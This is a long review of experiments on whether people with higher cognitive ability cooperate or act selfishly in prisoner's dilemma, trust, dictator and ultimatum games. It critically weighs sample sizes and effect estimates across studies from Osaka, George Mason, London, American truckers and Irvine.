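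Lower scorers lost little, if anything, through their choices in the longer indefinite game. They faced the same mix of partners as higher scorers because, unlike at Warwick, people of all abilities played together. An estimated 51 per cent of all participants played Always Defect, 36 per cent played Grim Trigger or Tit-for-Tat, and 7 per cent always cooperated. The share of conditional cooperators was about what Grim Trigger needed to earn as much as Always Defect, and the few unconditional cooperators made defection slightly more profitable. If we ignore errors, the two strategies would have earned almost exactly the same against this mix. Lower scorers did lose money in the two-round games, where they cooperated more often than higher scorers even though cooperating was clearly the worse choice.

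Higher scorers also responded more strongly to their partner's last move. In the indefinite games, a partner's cooperation in the previous round multiplied a higher scorer's odds of cooperating by 13.9, but a lower scorer's by only 1.6. If both cooperated a hypothetical 20 per cent of the time after a defection, the higher scorer would cooperate 78 per cent of the time after cooperation and the lower scorer 29 per cent. In the games with a known end, the difference was smaller, with odds multiplied by 3.9 for higher scorers and 2.6 for lower scorers.

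These figures partly reflect which pairs were already cooperating. Someone who cooperates in every round tends to keep a conditional partner cooperating, so the two players' moves will be correlated even if the first player ignores the second. Still, the gap in the indefinite games is very large, and it fits the higher scorers' greater use of Tit-for-Tat. The lower scorers' steady rate of about 25 per cent could come from a settled willingness to cooperate or from not paying much attention to the game, and their weak response to partners is consistent with either explanation.

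### How reliable the Osaka results are

Each person played only one version of the game, so the claim that higher scorers adapt rests on comparing different higher scorers across versions. Kawamura and colleagues gave the short, unpaid Raven test after the game, so a bad experience in the game could have affected how hard people tried on it. They also divided people at the median, which put someone with 8 correct answers in a different group from someone with 9, but the results were much the same when they raised the dividing line to 10.

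Age is another concern. Scores on tests of this kind usually fall as people get older, so the higher scorers were probably younger on average. Kawamura and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and personality, and the higher scorers still cooperated more in the longer indefinite game than in either the shorter one or the game of exactly four rounds.

The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. The simple tests treat every choice as independent, and the more careful ones allow for links between choices within a match but not between one person's choices in different matches. Each cell of the table had only 32 to 57 people. If individuals' cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, as they did in the George Mason experiment by Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, the gap between higher and lower scorers in any one version has a margin of error of about 12 points,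 which is larger than any of the four gaps. The evidence for the reversal is slightly stronger. From the exactly two-round game to the longer indefinite one, higher scorers' cooperation rose by 18 points relative to lower scorers', with a margin of about 17. The best-supported finding is the 22-point difference among higher scorers.

Besides the usual caution about small samples, the Osaka results are limited by low cooperation in every version of the game. Even higher scorers in the version most favourable to cooperation defected more often than they cooperated. With payoffs like those at Warwick, the reversal might have been larger, or lower scorers might have responded more.

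### Known games of ten rounds or more

Evidence from longer games does not support the idea that more able people cooperate less whenever a game has a known end, as they should if they simply recognised that such an end makes defection rational. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues analysed the choices of 167 students at George Mason University who played exactly ten rounds with the same partner. In each round, both players earned $1 if they both cooperated and 25 cents if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $1.50 and the other earned nothing.

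On average, both players in a pair cooperated in 22 per cent of rounds. When both players' Raven scores were one standard deviation higher (5.5 more correct answers out of 60), this rate was about 10 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The pair's earnings were also about 11 per cent higher, though that could be due to chance. A player's own score predicted only about 3 points more cooperation by that player, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

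Ability could matter for pairs but not for individuals because mutual cooperation depends on timing as well as on how often each player cooperates. Two players who each cooperate in four rounds out of ten can cooperate together as many as four times or not at all, depending on which rounds they choose. More able pairs may be better at cooperating in the same rounds. The two results may also differ less than they appear to, because a small effect of a player's own score and a small effect of the partner's score add up when both scores are high.

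The students' choices in the first two rounds give some support to the idea that abler players are better at sustaining cooperation. Ability did not predict who cooperated in round one, but after both players had cooperated, those with higher scores were more likely to cooperate again in round two. In one analysis, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 26 percentage point higher chance of cooperating again, but that analysis had to drop about half of the 51 relevant choices. A simpler analysis that kept them all found a difference of 11 points, which was only borderline significant. The direction agrees with the Warwick finding that low scorers more often defected straight after mutual cooperation, but 51 choices are too few to establish the size of the effect.

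Kawamura and colleagues cite another ten-round experiment, from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, as showing at most a weak effect of ability. In that experiment, 162 students took a reasoning test and, as a measure of altruism, divided €10 between themselves and a stranger. The researchers then grouped students who were similar on both measures. Everyone played ten one-shot games with changing partners, then three ten-round games, each with a new partner.

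In the one-shot games, students who were more altruistic cooperated more, and those who reasoned better cooperated less. Altruistic students who reasoned well cooperated about as often as selfish students who reasoned poorly. In the first repeated game, better reasoners cooperated more. Ten more correct answers on the 40-item test multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 0.4 in the one-shot games and by about 1.8 in the first repeated game. In the second and third repeated games, reasoning ability no longer made a clear difference.

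The Spanish researchers concluded that reasoning ability counteracts altruism in a one-shot game and reinforces it in the first repeated game. The second claim is doubtful, because altruism had no measurable effect of its own in the first repeated game, which left little to reinforce, and the four groups did not differ significantly. All students played the one-shot games first, and cooperation fell almost to zero during them, so some of the change may reflect what the students had learned there. But the reversal in the effect of reasoning matches the Osaka result, and in the Spanish study the same people played both kinds of game.

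The effect's disappearance is also easy to understand. With the Spanish payoffs, a player in a ten-round game needs to expect only about 11 per cent of the others to be conditional cooperators for cooperation to be worthwhile. People who don't see at once how attractive cooperation is can soon learn it from experience. Mutual cooperation rose from about 40 per cent of rounds in the first two repeated games to about 60 per cent in the third.

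Two studies used much longer games. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins play the prisoner's dilemma to test whether closer genetic relatives cooperate more. They found that identical twins did. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that the twins played 100 rounds and that a pair's average IQ correlated at 0.31 with mutual cooperation and −0.27 with mutual defection. They also describe a 1974 experiment by Terhune with 150 rounds, in which the correlation between a pair's average score and mutual cooperation was only 0.1 and could have been due to chance.

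A correlation of 0.31 means that average IQ accounts for about a tenth of the variation in mutual cooperation between pairs. The twins are also an unusual test of games that end, because they knew they were playing with their own twin, whom most of them would presumably see again. If someone defected in the last round, their twin might bring it up later.

### Why selfish players cooperate until late

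In 1982, Kreps and three other economists showed how selfish players could cooperate for most of a game with a known end. As Embrey and colleagues summarise it, cooperation can be part of an equilibrium if players are unsure what kind of partner they have. The table uses the George Mason payoffs to show why. It gives a player's total earnings over ten rounds for three plans, against a partner who plays Grim Trigger to the end and against one who always defects.

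| Player's plan | Partner plays Grim Trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | $3.75 | $2.50 |
| Play Grim Trigger to the end | $10.00 | $2.25 |
| Play Grim Trigger, but defect in round ten whatever happens | $10.50 | $2.25 |

The third plan earns $6.75 more than always defecting if the partner plays Grim Trigger, and only 25 cents less if the partner always defects. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is at least a 4 per cent chance that the partner plays Grim Trigger. A selfish player should therefore start by cooperating unless almost certain that the partner will defect.

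A selfish partner can make the same calculation and has a reason to pretend to be a conditional cooperator. By cooperating early, each player keeps up a reputation that makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate too. This works as long as each thinks the other might keep cooperating, even if neither is kind or believes the other is.

This cooperation becomes fragile near the end. If both players plan to defect in round ten, each earns $9.25. A player who defects in round nine instead earns $9.75, and a partner who expects this does better to defect in round eight. With complete certainty, this reasoning would continue back to round one. But a player who does not know the partner's plan has reason to wait, because each round of defecting too early against a Grim Trigger partner costs 75 cents. Defecting one round after the partner costs only 25 cents compared with defecting at the same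 time.

People broadly follow this pattern. At George Mason, 52 per cent of students cooperated in the first round, an average of 40 per cent in rounds two to nine, and 23 per cent in the last. In Dal Bó's games of exactly four rounds, cooperation fell from 35 per cent in the first round to 11 per cent in the fourth, about the same as in his one-shot games. Cooperation was 35 per cent in the fourth round of his indefinite games with δ = 0.75. Players in both games had had the same number of rounds in which their partners could disappoint them, so the known end must explain much of the difference.

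Cooper et al. (1996) tested whether altruism or reputation building better explains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó cites their experiment as evidence that people cooperate more in finitely repeated games than in one-shot games, which altruism alone would not explain. Altruism may still explain some of the cooperation that remains in the last round, when a reputation no longer has value in the game.

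Embrey and colleagues tested another explanation for cooperation in long games, that people can't reason back from a distant last round. If this were the main reason, weak reasoners should cooperate most. The study compared a four-round game with an eight-round game whose payoffs made cooperation less attractive, so that players in both games needed to expect the same share of conditional cooperators, about 40 per cent, for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the number of steps of reasoning mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more at the start of the longer game, but opening cooperation was similar in the two games, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent.

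In the eight-round game most favourable to cooperation, the share of students who cooperated in the first round rose to nearly 90 per cent as they gained experience over 30 matches, while cooperation in the last round fell towards zero. An average over all rounds would have hidden both changes.

The claim that ability leads to selfish play in games with a known end therefore depends on what "selfish play" means. An able, selfish player might defect throughout a two-round game with the Osaka payoffs, yet cooperate in nine of the ten rounds at George Mason. If selfish play means defecting from the first round, the claim holds only where players have little to gain from a reputation or expect almost nobody to cooperate. If it means pursuing one's own earnings, frequent cooperation in a long game is not evidence against the claim.

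Reputation building also implies that able players should defect more than others in the last round, even if they cooperated more before it. In the second round of the two-round Osaka game, higher scorers cooperated about 14 per cent of the time and lower scorers about 25 per cent. But higher scorers had also cooperated less in the first round, so they were hardly building a reputation to exploit in the second.

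An experiment by Duffy and Smith, described by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, comes closer to showing both parts of the pattern. Groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while each player remembered a number of either two or seven digits. The longer number left players less mental capacity for the game. Players with the shorter number tended to cooperate more in the early rounds and then moved faster towards mutual defection in the last five. The evidence is weak, since the early difference was only borderline significant, and a memory task is not the same as a lasting difference in ability. However, the experimenters decided who had more spare capacity, so wealth, schooling and personality are unlikely to explain the result.

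## One-shot games: do more able people defect?

If able people cooperate in long games only because it earns them more, they should defect when they meet an anonymous stranger just once. The students at Universitat Jaume I who reasoned better cooperated less in one-shot games. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) make the same claim more directly in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. However, a much larger experiment with truck drivers suggests the opposite.

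### Sixty-eight students in London

Kanazawa and Fontaine recruited 68 people at the London School of Economics, most of them students. Each played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner in another room whom they never met. If both cooperated, each earned 3, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the partner nothing. Players had five minutes to choose. They then took a 20-minute, 33-question test similar to the Raven test.

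Of the 38 people with scores at or below the median, 20 cooperated (53 per cent), compared with 11 of the 30 with higher scores (37 per cent). The gap of 16 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23 points, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. In Kanazawa and Fontaine's main analysis, which uses the exact scores converted to an IQ scale, the odds of cooperating fell by about 4 per cent with each extra point and nearly halved over 15 points. This result is statistically significant but very imprecise, because the data fit anything from a 4 per cent to a 72 per cent reduction over 15 points.

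The relationship also appeared only in the lower half of the sample. Among people below the median, ten more IQ points went with 90 per cent lower estimated odds of cooperating, an implausibly large effect. Among people above the median, higher scores went with slightly more cooperation, but not significantly. Only three of the 68 had an estimated IQ below 100, so most people in the lower half were still above the average for the general population.

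The experiment also tested whether what players saw while deciding affected their choices. About half saw a blank screen, and the others saw a video of a young man who seemed to be playing the same game and sometimes looked up at the camera. Players who saw the video cooperated 56 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the rest, although both groups' choices were equally anonymous.

Kanazawa and Fontaine explain both results through evolution. They argue that the human brain struggles with situations that did not exist for our distant ancestors, who rarely dealt with anyone anonymously or could be sure of never meeting someone again. In their view, people cooperate in a one-shot game because they half-consciously treat it as an ordinary encounter in which reputation matters, and a face on a screen strengthens that impression. They also hold that general intelligence evolved to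 handle new problems, so more intelligent people should be better at grasping that the game is anonymous and ends after one round.

The link with test scores does little to support this theory, because we would expect the same link under any account in which reasoning helps people see that defecting pays more. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that the video should influence less intelligent people more. The video did seem to affect only the lower-scoring half, but the difference between the halves was not significant (p is about 0.07 if we compare the two estimates directly). The video may also have worked more simply, by reminding players that their partner was a real person.

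No one seems to have published a direct replication. The Spanish result, from a different kind of one-shot experiment, makes the finding more believable, but a sample of 68 is too small to show how large the effect is.

Even a solid replication would leave the motive for defecting unclear. Players in this game choose at the same time, so a person may defect out of greed or because they expect their partner to defect. Kanazawa and Fontaine did not ask players what they expected.

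### A thousand truck drivers

Letting one player move first removes this uncertainty for the second. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers*, did this with 1,066 trainee drivers at a large American trucking company. Two players each had $5. The first could send all or none of it to the second, who could then send back any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. If both sent $5, each ended with $10 instead of $5, but each could earn more by keeping the money, so this is a prisoner's dilemma played in turn.

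All trainees made choices for both roles before the computer assigned them one. As second movers, they decided how much to return if the first mover sent $5 and how much if the first mover sent nothing. They also guessed what others would do and earned extra for accurate guesses. The ability measures included a Raven test, which Burks and colleagues scaled from 0 to 1.

A first mover may send money out of kindness or as an investment. Sending means giving up $5, and the experimenters double whatever the second mover returns, so sending is profitable only if it raises that return by more than $2.50. Second movers returned an average of $3.63 after receiving money and $1.70 after receiving nothing. Sending therefore lost the first mover about $1.14 on average, but players didn't know this when they chose.

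The second mover decides after the partner has moved, and nothing follows, so every dollar returned is a dollar lost. A selfish second mover therefore returns nothing, whatever the partner sent. If able people are selfish when it is safe, they should return less than others, even to a partner who sent them everything.

The table compares trainees at three points on the scale, based on estimates by Burks and colleagues. The average score was about 0.8.

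| | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's expected gain from sending $5 | −$2.29 | −$0.98 | +$0.33 |
| Returned after receiving money | $3.36 | $3.63 | $3.89 |
| Returned after receiving nothing | $2.20 | $1.73 | $1.25 |

Higher scorers were more likely to send money as first movers, and the top row shows one reason. They expected second movers to reward generosity and punish meanness more sharply, so sending looked more profitable to them. They overestimated this advantage, because second movers who received nothing returned more than high scorers had guessed.

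Expected profit does not seem to explain all of the link between ability and sending. Burks and colleagues found that ability still predicted sending after controlling for each player's expected gain. Kanazawa and Fontaine object that the effect loses significance once attitudes to risk are taken into account, but the tables in the 2008 version of the truckers study don't support this. For a player who expected to break even, moving from the bottom to the top of the ability scale raised the chance of sending by an estimated 22 percentage points, and by 34 points when the analysis also included age, sex, income and the number of lotteries the player had accepted.

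The second movers' choices are stronger evidence against the idea that more able people are selfish when it is safe, because higher scorers returned more to a partner who had sent money. But they were not more generous overall. About 67 per cent of first movers sent their money. If we weight returns to senders and non-senders by that split, second movers at all three points on the scale gave back about $3.00 on average. Higher scorers distinguished more sharply between partners who had sent money and those who had not. Higher scorers in Osaka had also responded more strongly to their partner's last move, but there the partner could reply.

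Carelessness could produce some of this pattern. Someone who picks a return at random gives $2.50 on average whether the partner was generous or mean, which is less than generous partners usually get back and more than mean ones do. If low scorers answered at random more often, they would seem less responsive even if they had the same motives as everyone else. Low scorers did make more inconsistent choices in the lottery tasks. But random answers alone don't explain the pattern well, because to account for the gap between scores of 0.6 and 1.0, about 38 per cent of the lower scorers would have to answer at random after receiving money, and about 76 per cent after receiving nothing.

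The trainees played anonymously, but with people on the same course whom they might later work with. Burks and colleagues acknowledge that some may therefore have treated the game as part of a longer relationship. Higher scorers may also have cared about fairness, or about increasing the total that the two players earned. The effects were small. Raven scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in returns to a generous partner and 3 per cent in returns to a mean one.

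### When the other player can refuse

Another way to separate generosity from strategy is to have the same person play two games that differ only in the other player's power to respond. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has to accept the offer. In an ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A person who is fair only out of self-interest should offer a decent share in the ultimatum game and little or nothing in the dictator game.

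In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* (2018), Inaba, Inoue and colleagues had 121 students at Hokkaido University divide 1,000 yen in a dictator game and an ultimatum game. On average, the students gave 271 yen as dictators and 403 yen in the ultimatum game, where the recipient could refuse. They then took the Cognitive Reflection Test.

More reflective students gave less as dictators (a correlation of −0.29) and may also have offered slightly less in the ultimatum game (−0.18, p = 0.06). The gap between the two games was wider for reflective students because they gave less as dictators, not because the threat of rejection made them offer more than others did.

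Ability may have made little difference in the ultimatum game because selfish and fair-minded proposers both have reason to offer close to half. About 57 per cent of the students would have rejected an offer of 200 yen, so a proposer who made that offer could expect only about 344 yen (43 per cent of 800). An even split earns the proposer 500 yen if the recipient accepts it.

Toshio Yamagishi, one of Inaba's co-authors, had already found the same pattern in a larger and more varied sample. His team tested 411 adults in their twenties to fifties, according to Tamagawa University's press release *人々は直感的に利他的に振る舞う* ("People behave altruistically by intuition", 2016). They measured ability with a task that required planning around other people's self-interest. The player put 500 yen in one box and 100 yen in another, knowing that a second person would choose a box and keep the money in it. A third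 person would then choose one of two envelopes inside that box, and the colour of that envelope determined the player's payment. To do well, the player had to work backwards from the best envelope to the box that the second person should be tempted to choose.

The team used results on this task from 386 people. The strategic thinkers among them gave less than others in the dictator game but made similar offers in the ultimatum game. In *Cognitive and Emotional Theory of Mind in the Ultimatum Game*, a talk on related data from 470 people, Yamagishi noted that almost everyone made a fairly even offer when the recipient could refuse. He concluded that sharing is the habitual response and that pursuing one's own interest takes self-control.

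This interpretation goes beyond the data on giving. Yamagishi's team found that more selfish dictators had a thicker dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control. But *Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference* reviews conflicting evidence, including studies in which suppressing this region made people less generous. Experiments that hurried or distracted dictators, meant to make them rely on intuition, also show little overall effect on giving. Able people may give less as dictators without suppressing any impulse to share.

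Inaba and colleagues also tested whether people act more selfishly when it is safe to do so. In one version of the ultimatum game, a computer replaced half of the offers with its own, so recipients could not tell whether a low offer came from the proposer. Average offers fell from 403 to 355 yen, by about the same amount for more and less reflective students. If reflective people were especially likely to exploit a safe opportunity, they should have cut their offers more. The students played the games in a fixed order, with the dictator game first, so their earlier choices may have influenced this result.

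A recipient who turns down a small offer in the Ultimatum Game loses money and, if the game is one-shot, gets no later benefit. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of research on recipients, reports that people with higher ability accept lower offers. Either selfishness or forgiveness could explain this. In repeated games, however, high scorers at Warwick punished defection at least as often as low scorers did. Being unwilling to give up money to punish would have let their partners exploit them.

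### The calculating few

Some able people are selfish whenever it is safe. For *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014), Yamagishi and colleagues had 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs play several economic games. Thirty-one of them, or 7 per cent, always kept everything for themselves. They had high IQs and thought carefully before deciding. According to PsyPost, which quotes the study, they were also less impulsive than people who consistently cooperated.

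Another 39 people were almost as selfish but acted on impulse, so most of the very selfish people in the sample were not calculating. Most of the intelligent people were not very selfish. Even if all 31 people in the calculating group had been in the top half of the sample by IQ, they would have made up only 14 per cent of that half. A small group like this can create a negative correlation between ability and giving even if the two are unrelated among everyone else.

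### Dictator games that disagree

Outside Japan the results are less consistent. *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2011) describes two earlier experiments, by Brandstätter and Güth (2002) and Ben-Ner and colleagues (2004), in which people who did better on cognitive tests gave less in dictator games. Ben-Ner and colleagues used the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test, and found a stronger effect among women than men. *Pro-sociality and strategic reasoning in economic decisions* describes a similar finding by Bayer and Renou that more strategic participants were less generous than those who did not reason ahead at all.

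Chen and colleagues' own experiment gave more mixed results. Students at Rutgers University-Camden divided money in class, some in an ordinary $10 dictator game and others in a version where each dollar they gave up was worth $3 to the recipient. The researchers obtained the students' grades and SAT scores from the university. Students who ranked 20 percentile points higher on the math SAT kept about 80 cents less, but those with a grade average one point higher on a four-point scale kept about $1.20 more. Verbal SAT scores made no clear difference.

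If general reasoning ability made people more generous or more selfish, mathematics scores and grades should not predict opposite behavior. The result for grades also depends on the sample, since the effect was clear only among the 86 students with SAT scores. Among all 185 students with known grades, it was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also gave students nine small decisions in which being selfish could gain them at most about 12 cents in total. Students with better grades were more generous in these decisions. They seem to have been willing to help when it cost them almost nothing, but less willing when they could keep $10. *Angels and Demons* describes a similar result from Chapman University in California. Corgnet and colleagues found that more reflective students there cared less about equal shares but were also less spiteful, and called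 them mildly altruistic.

Dictator games and the truckers' game may disagree partly because they differ in how much the recipient gains from each dollar given. An ordinary dictator only moves money from one person to another, whereas each dollar that a truck driver returned was worth two to the partner. A person who cares more about the total than about equal shares would keep the money in a dictator game but return it in the truckers' game. This can't explain why more able drivers returned less to partners who had sent nothing, since the experimenters doubled those returns too. It also fits badly with the London result, because cooperating there always raised the players' combined earnings.

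Ability may also make no difference in some populations. Kanazawa and Fontaine cite research by Han and colleagues in which more intelligent Chinese children were no more or less generous than their classmates in dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. The more intelligent children were more generous only in a complicated ultimatum game in which the players swapped roles. Swapping roles lets the other player respond, so this result looks more like the pattern in repeated games.

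### A mixed record

The evidence that more able people are selfish when it is safe is mixed. The most consistent support comes from the Japanese dictator games, but the largest experiment that included a generous partner found that more able people gave more back. There seems to be no meta-analysis of cognitive ability and one-shot giving, so there is no overall estimate.

The closest comparison is a meta-analysis of personality by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), who combined 770 studies of six economic games. Across 51 broad and narrow traits, the average correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. The correlation of −0.29 between reflection and dictator giving at Hokkaido lies outside this range. It is not necessarily wrong, because it comes from a single study and averages over many studies are usually less extreme. But it would be surprising if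 a short reasoning test predicted giving better than every personality trait in the meta-analysis.

Small studies tend to exaggerate in this way. Inaba and colleagues used test results from 116 students, and in a sample of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.1, such a study would usually miss it, and any significant result would overstate it. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 four times out of five takes about 780 people. Of the experiments on one-shot giving described here, only the one with truck drivers was that large. Its correlations were about 0.10 for returns to a generous partner and −0.16 for returns to a mean one.

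Studies of bribery and of behaviour outside the laboratory give little support to the idea that more able people are more selfish. In *Intelligence and bribing behavior in a one-shot game* (Shaw, Vásquez and LeClair, 2013), a laboratory study that presented players with a realistic temptation, those with higher IQs were less likely to offer a bribe. A much larger study, using administrative records on 1.2 million people, found that those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give to charity, vote and own an environmentally friendly car. The association remained when the researchers compared twins. One of the researchers, Oscar Erixson, says in Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) that education also matters but that intelligence has an influence of its own.

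Selfishness would usually have been safe in these cases too, because a person who gives nothing to charity rarely faces any penalty and a single vote almost never changes the result of an election. These are not one-shot games, though, since donors may enjoy recognition and neighbours can see what car a person drives.

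## Playing against a computer whose strategy is known

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had participants play an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer they knew was following Grim Trigger. Unlike in one-shot experiments, participants' choices could affect later rounds, but nobody else gained from their cooperation and they didn't have to guess their partner's strategy. They only had to work out which choices would earn them the most, which makes the experiment an unusually direct test of strategic competence.

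### The rule that pays best

A player who cooperated with the computer earned 75 points a round, and one who defected on it earned 120 that round. The computer then defected for the rest of the match, and the player could earn 30 points a round by defecting too or 15 by cooperating.

A first defection therefore gains 45 points once and loses 45 points in each of the δ/(1 − δ) later rounds that the player can expect. Cooperating pays at least as well as long as

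45 ≤ 45 × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

The chance of another round, δ, is the same throughout a match, so the best choice is too. The player should cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round if it is below 0.5. Only implausibly strong risk aversion would change this at any of the δ values Duffy and colleagues used.

Duffy and colleagues tested 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, who took part online under supervision, and 149 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone played 24 matches, four at each of six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. Cooperating was the better choice in only eight of them. After referees asked whether the results were robust, the researchers tested another 101 Irvine students in person, with values of δ from 0.1 to 0.85. In these sessions, cooperating was better in 16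 of the 24 matches.

Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before they could start, and the screen announced the computer's next move before each choice. The study measured ability with a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, and each group averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 correct answers. Both the game and this test require arithmetic, so scores on a Raven test might have been less strongly linked to performance.

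### How closely people followed it

Two of the 100 online students, one of the 149 workers and three of the 101 in-person students made the best choice every time. Even someone who chose correctly 98 per cent of the time would have only a 38 per cent chance of getting all 48 choices in the online sessions right. But only about 5, 3 and 8 per cent of the three groups, respectively, made the best choice roughly 95 per cent of the time or more. Most people fell far short of that, and the group averages were 65, 60 and 58 per cent.

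These averages somewhat understate how well people played. Judging from the published figures, once a player has defected in a match where cooperation was best, none of that player's later choices in the match count as optimal. One early mistake in a long match can therefore count many times. In opening rounds, which don't have this problem, the three groups chose correctly 70, 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

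Many participants would have done better by ignoring δ. In the online sessions, a participant who always cooperated or always defected would have earned 3,600 points, compared with 4,050 for one who followed the best rule. Sixteen per cent of the students and 29 per cent of the workers earned less than 3,600. In the in-person sessions, 86 per cent of the students earned less than they would have by always cooperating.

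The online students did respond to δ, opening with cooperation 10 per cent of the time at δ = 0.1 and 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. Dal Bó and Fréchette's statistical model predicts smaller rises for games between people, from 46 to 56 per cent among beginners and from 16 to 63 per cent after 25 matches. Knowing what the partner would do seems to have made it easier for the students to take the length of the game into account.

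Even so, more than half of each online group cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4, where defecting earned slightly more. Players who made this mistake lost only 9 points on average if they defected from the next round on. At δ = 0.1 the same mistake lost them 36 points, and a quarter of the online workers still made it. Kindness would be a natural explanation for such cooperation in a game between people, but here the other player was a computer.

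The in-person students opened with cooperation slightly too rarely, in 14.8 matches on average when the best number was 16, although Duffy and colleagues write in their introduction that this group cooperated too much. The online groups did so too often, in 11.5 and 12.5 matches when the best number was 8. Both results fit imprecise responses to δ better than a simple preference for cooperation.

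### Ability and the bias towards cooperation

People with higher test scores earned more points. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 26 more points among the online students, 62 among the workers and 68 among the in-person students, though the last figure was only borderline significant. Trying to cooperate after defecting is always a mistake against Grim Trigger, and in the online groups, people in the upper half of test scores did this far less often. Among the workers, the upper half made 1.0 such attempts on average, compared with 3.8 for the lower half.

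Higher scorers were also more sensitive to δ in the online groups. Among the workers, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased cooperation by an estimated 63 percentage points in the upper half of scorers and 33 points in the lower half. The gap was smaller among the online students (73 and 62 points), and the in-person students showed no such gap.

But higher scorers did not cooperate more often overall. In all three groups, one more correct answer changed the estimated rate of cooperation by at most one percentage point. At Warwick, strategic competence usually led to cooperation because δ in the main comparison was far above the threshold. At Irvine, competent play sometimes meant cooperating and sometimes defecting.

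In an earlier version of *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) described "two gradients" in the play of the online students. They classified each match by its pattern, such as cooperating throughout, and used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many measurements. The first dimension ran from a lasting bias towards defection to a lasting bias towards cooperation, and accounted for 69 per cent of the variation the patterns shared. The second ran from frequent mistakes to optimal play and accounted for 28 per cent. Test scores predicted only a student's position on the second dimension, and that link was borderline significant. The bias towards cooperation was weaker among women and, among students with lower test scores, stronger in those who called themselves patient.

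Duffy and colleagues dropped the factor analysis and the phrase "two gradients" from the 2026 version, but a narrower form of the finding remains. Participants rated their patience (how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later) from 0 to 10. Among people in the lower half on the reflection test, each extra point was associated with 4 percentage points more cooperation in the online student group, 3 points among the workers (borderline significant) and 2 points among the in-person students. The appendix text describes the relationship for in-person students as negative, but the table shows a positive one. In the upper half, patience had no clear relationship with cooperation in any group.

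Patience should not have mattered, because participants received all their money at the end. Duffy and colleagues explain the link with a model of inattention. Each player starts with a default estimate, d, of how much better cooperating is than defecting, based on life outside the laboratory. Thinking about the game produces a second estimate, s, which is right on average but imprecise. The player combines them as

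estimate = λ·s + (1 − λ)·d,

where λ is closer to 1 for people who reason more precisely, and cooperates if the result is positive. At δ = 0.1, always cooperating earns 40 points less than always defecting. Suppose that two people share a default of +20. If λ is 0.9, the average estimate is −34, and the person will usually defect. If λ is 0.3, it is +2, and the person will cooperate slightly more often than not. On this account, patient people have a higher default because cooperation usually pays off for them elsewhere, and less precise reasoners rely on it more.

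The evidence for this part of the model is weaker than the evidence that ability improves play. Duffy and colleagues examined seven self-reported traits, and the effect of patience differs clearly between the lower and upper halves only among the online students.

The bias towards cooperation also differs from a cooperative disposition, since people who said they were willing to give to good causes did not cooperate more with the computer. Twelve of the 350 participants cooperated in every round of every match, which could reflect habit, indifference to the money or a simple rule for getting through the session.

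### Betting that the match is about to end

In each group, between 69 and 78 per cent of people cooperated for a few rounds and then defected for the rest of the match at least once. This is never the best plan when δ is constant, but it would be very profitable for someone who knew which round was the last, because the computer could not punish the defection. Duffy and colleagues think that some players were trying to guess the last round, which they call "end-timing". These players seem to have believed that a match was more likely to end the longer it had lasted, which resembles the gambler's fallacy.

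The table shows, as an example, one in-person student's choices in the matches with δ above 0.5 in which this student defected.

| δ | Expected length in rounds | Round of the student's first defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3 | 3, 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5, 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 6, 6, 7 |

The student almost certainly planned these defections, since each came so close to the expected length of the match. Four of the ten were in the last round, and each gained the student 45 points. The other six matches continued for one to ten more rounds. Over all ten matches, the student earned 945 points less than they would have by cooperating throughout.

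Late defections did not become rarer with practice, as they should have if they were mostly slips. Among the online students, the share of matches with end-timing rose from 10 to 14 per cent between the first and second halves of the session, while the share in which someone cooperated after their own defection fell from 8 to 4 per cent. The workers changed in the same way. In the in-person sessions, the rise in end-timing over the whole session was small enough to be due to chance. The 2021 version adds that of the seven students who defected late most often, only one ever cooperated after defecting, compared with about half of all students. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a match can count as only one of the two patterns.

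These results challenge Proto and colleagues' decision to count every defection straight after mutual cooperation as an error and attribute it to goal neglect. A player who defects, betting that the round is the last, also makes a mistake if the aim is to earn points, but that player has misjudged a probability while carrying out the plan correctly. An error rate that combines such bets with slips is therefore a poor measure of how reliably people follow their strategies.

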